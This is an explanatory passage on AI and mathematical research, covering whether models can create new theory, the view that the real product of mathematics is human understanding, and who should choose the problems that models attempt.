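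Besides answering existing questions, mathematicians invent concepts and theories that lead to questions nobody had thought of. Before the October release, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* observed that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had applied known techniques, and that creating new theory would be a significant step forward. A system that is only given problems may still invent a concept when a proof needs one, but it has no way to decide which of its concepts are worth developing into theories.

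Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only what is left over. If this is right, people can't make up for everything a science-only AI lacks just by choosing its problems. A good explanation depends on what the reader already knows and finds difficult, so an AI without a model of people would probably explain its proofs badly. Mathematicians, or a separate AI that does know about people, would have to make the proofs understandable.

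If people make the choice, it also matters which people make it. In the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, researchers warn that mathematicians could lose control of their research agenda if technical feasibility or commercial interests shape the research, according to IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. A group of leading mathematicians that OpenAI had helped to assemble asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish the results but continued the tests. The problems came from mathematicians, but the company decided which ones to give its model and when.

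People may also struggle to keep up with models. Mathematicians built up their famous open problems over decades or centuries, and models can now attempt thousands of problems in a single project. If good problems become scarce, builders may want a model to suggest new ones and have mathematicians pick from the list. People would still make the final choice, but it would take a lot of their time. Mathematicians couldn't yet let a judge choose for them with much confidence, because in experiments by Mishra and colleagues, language models could hardly predict which model-written problems people would find interesting.
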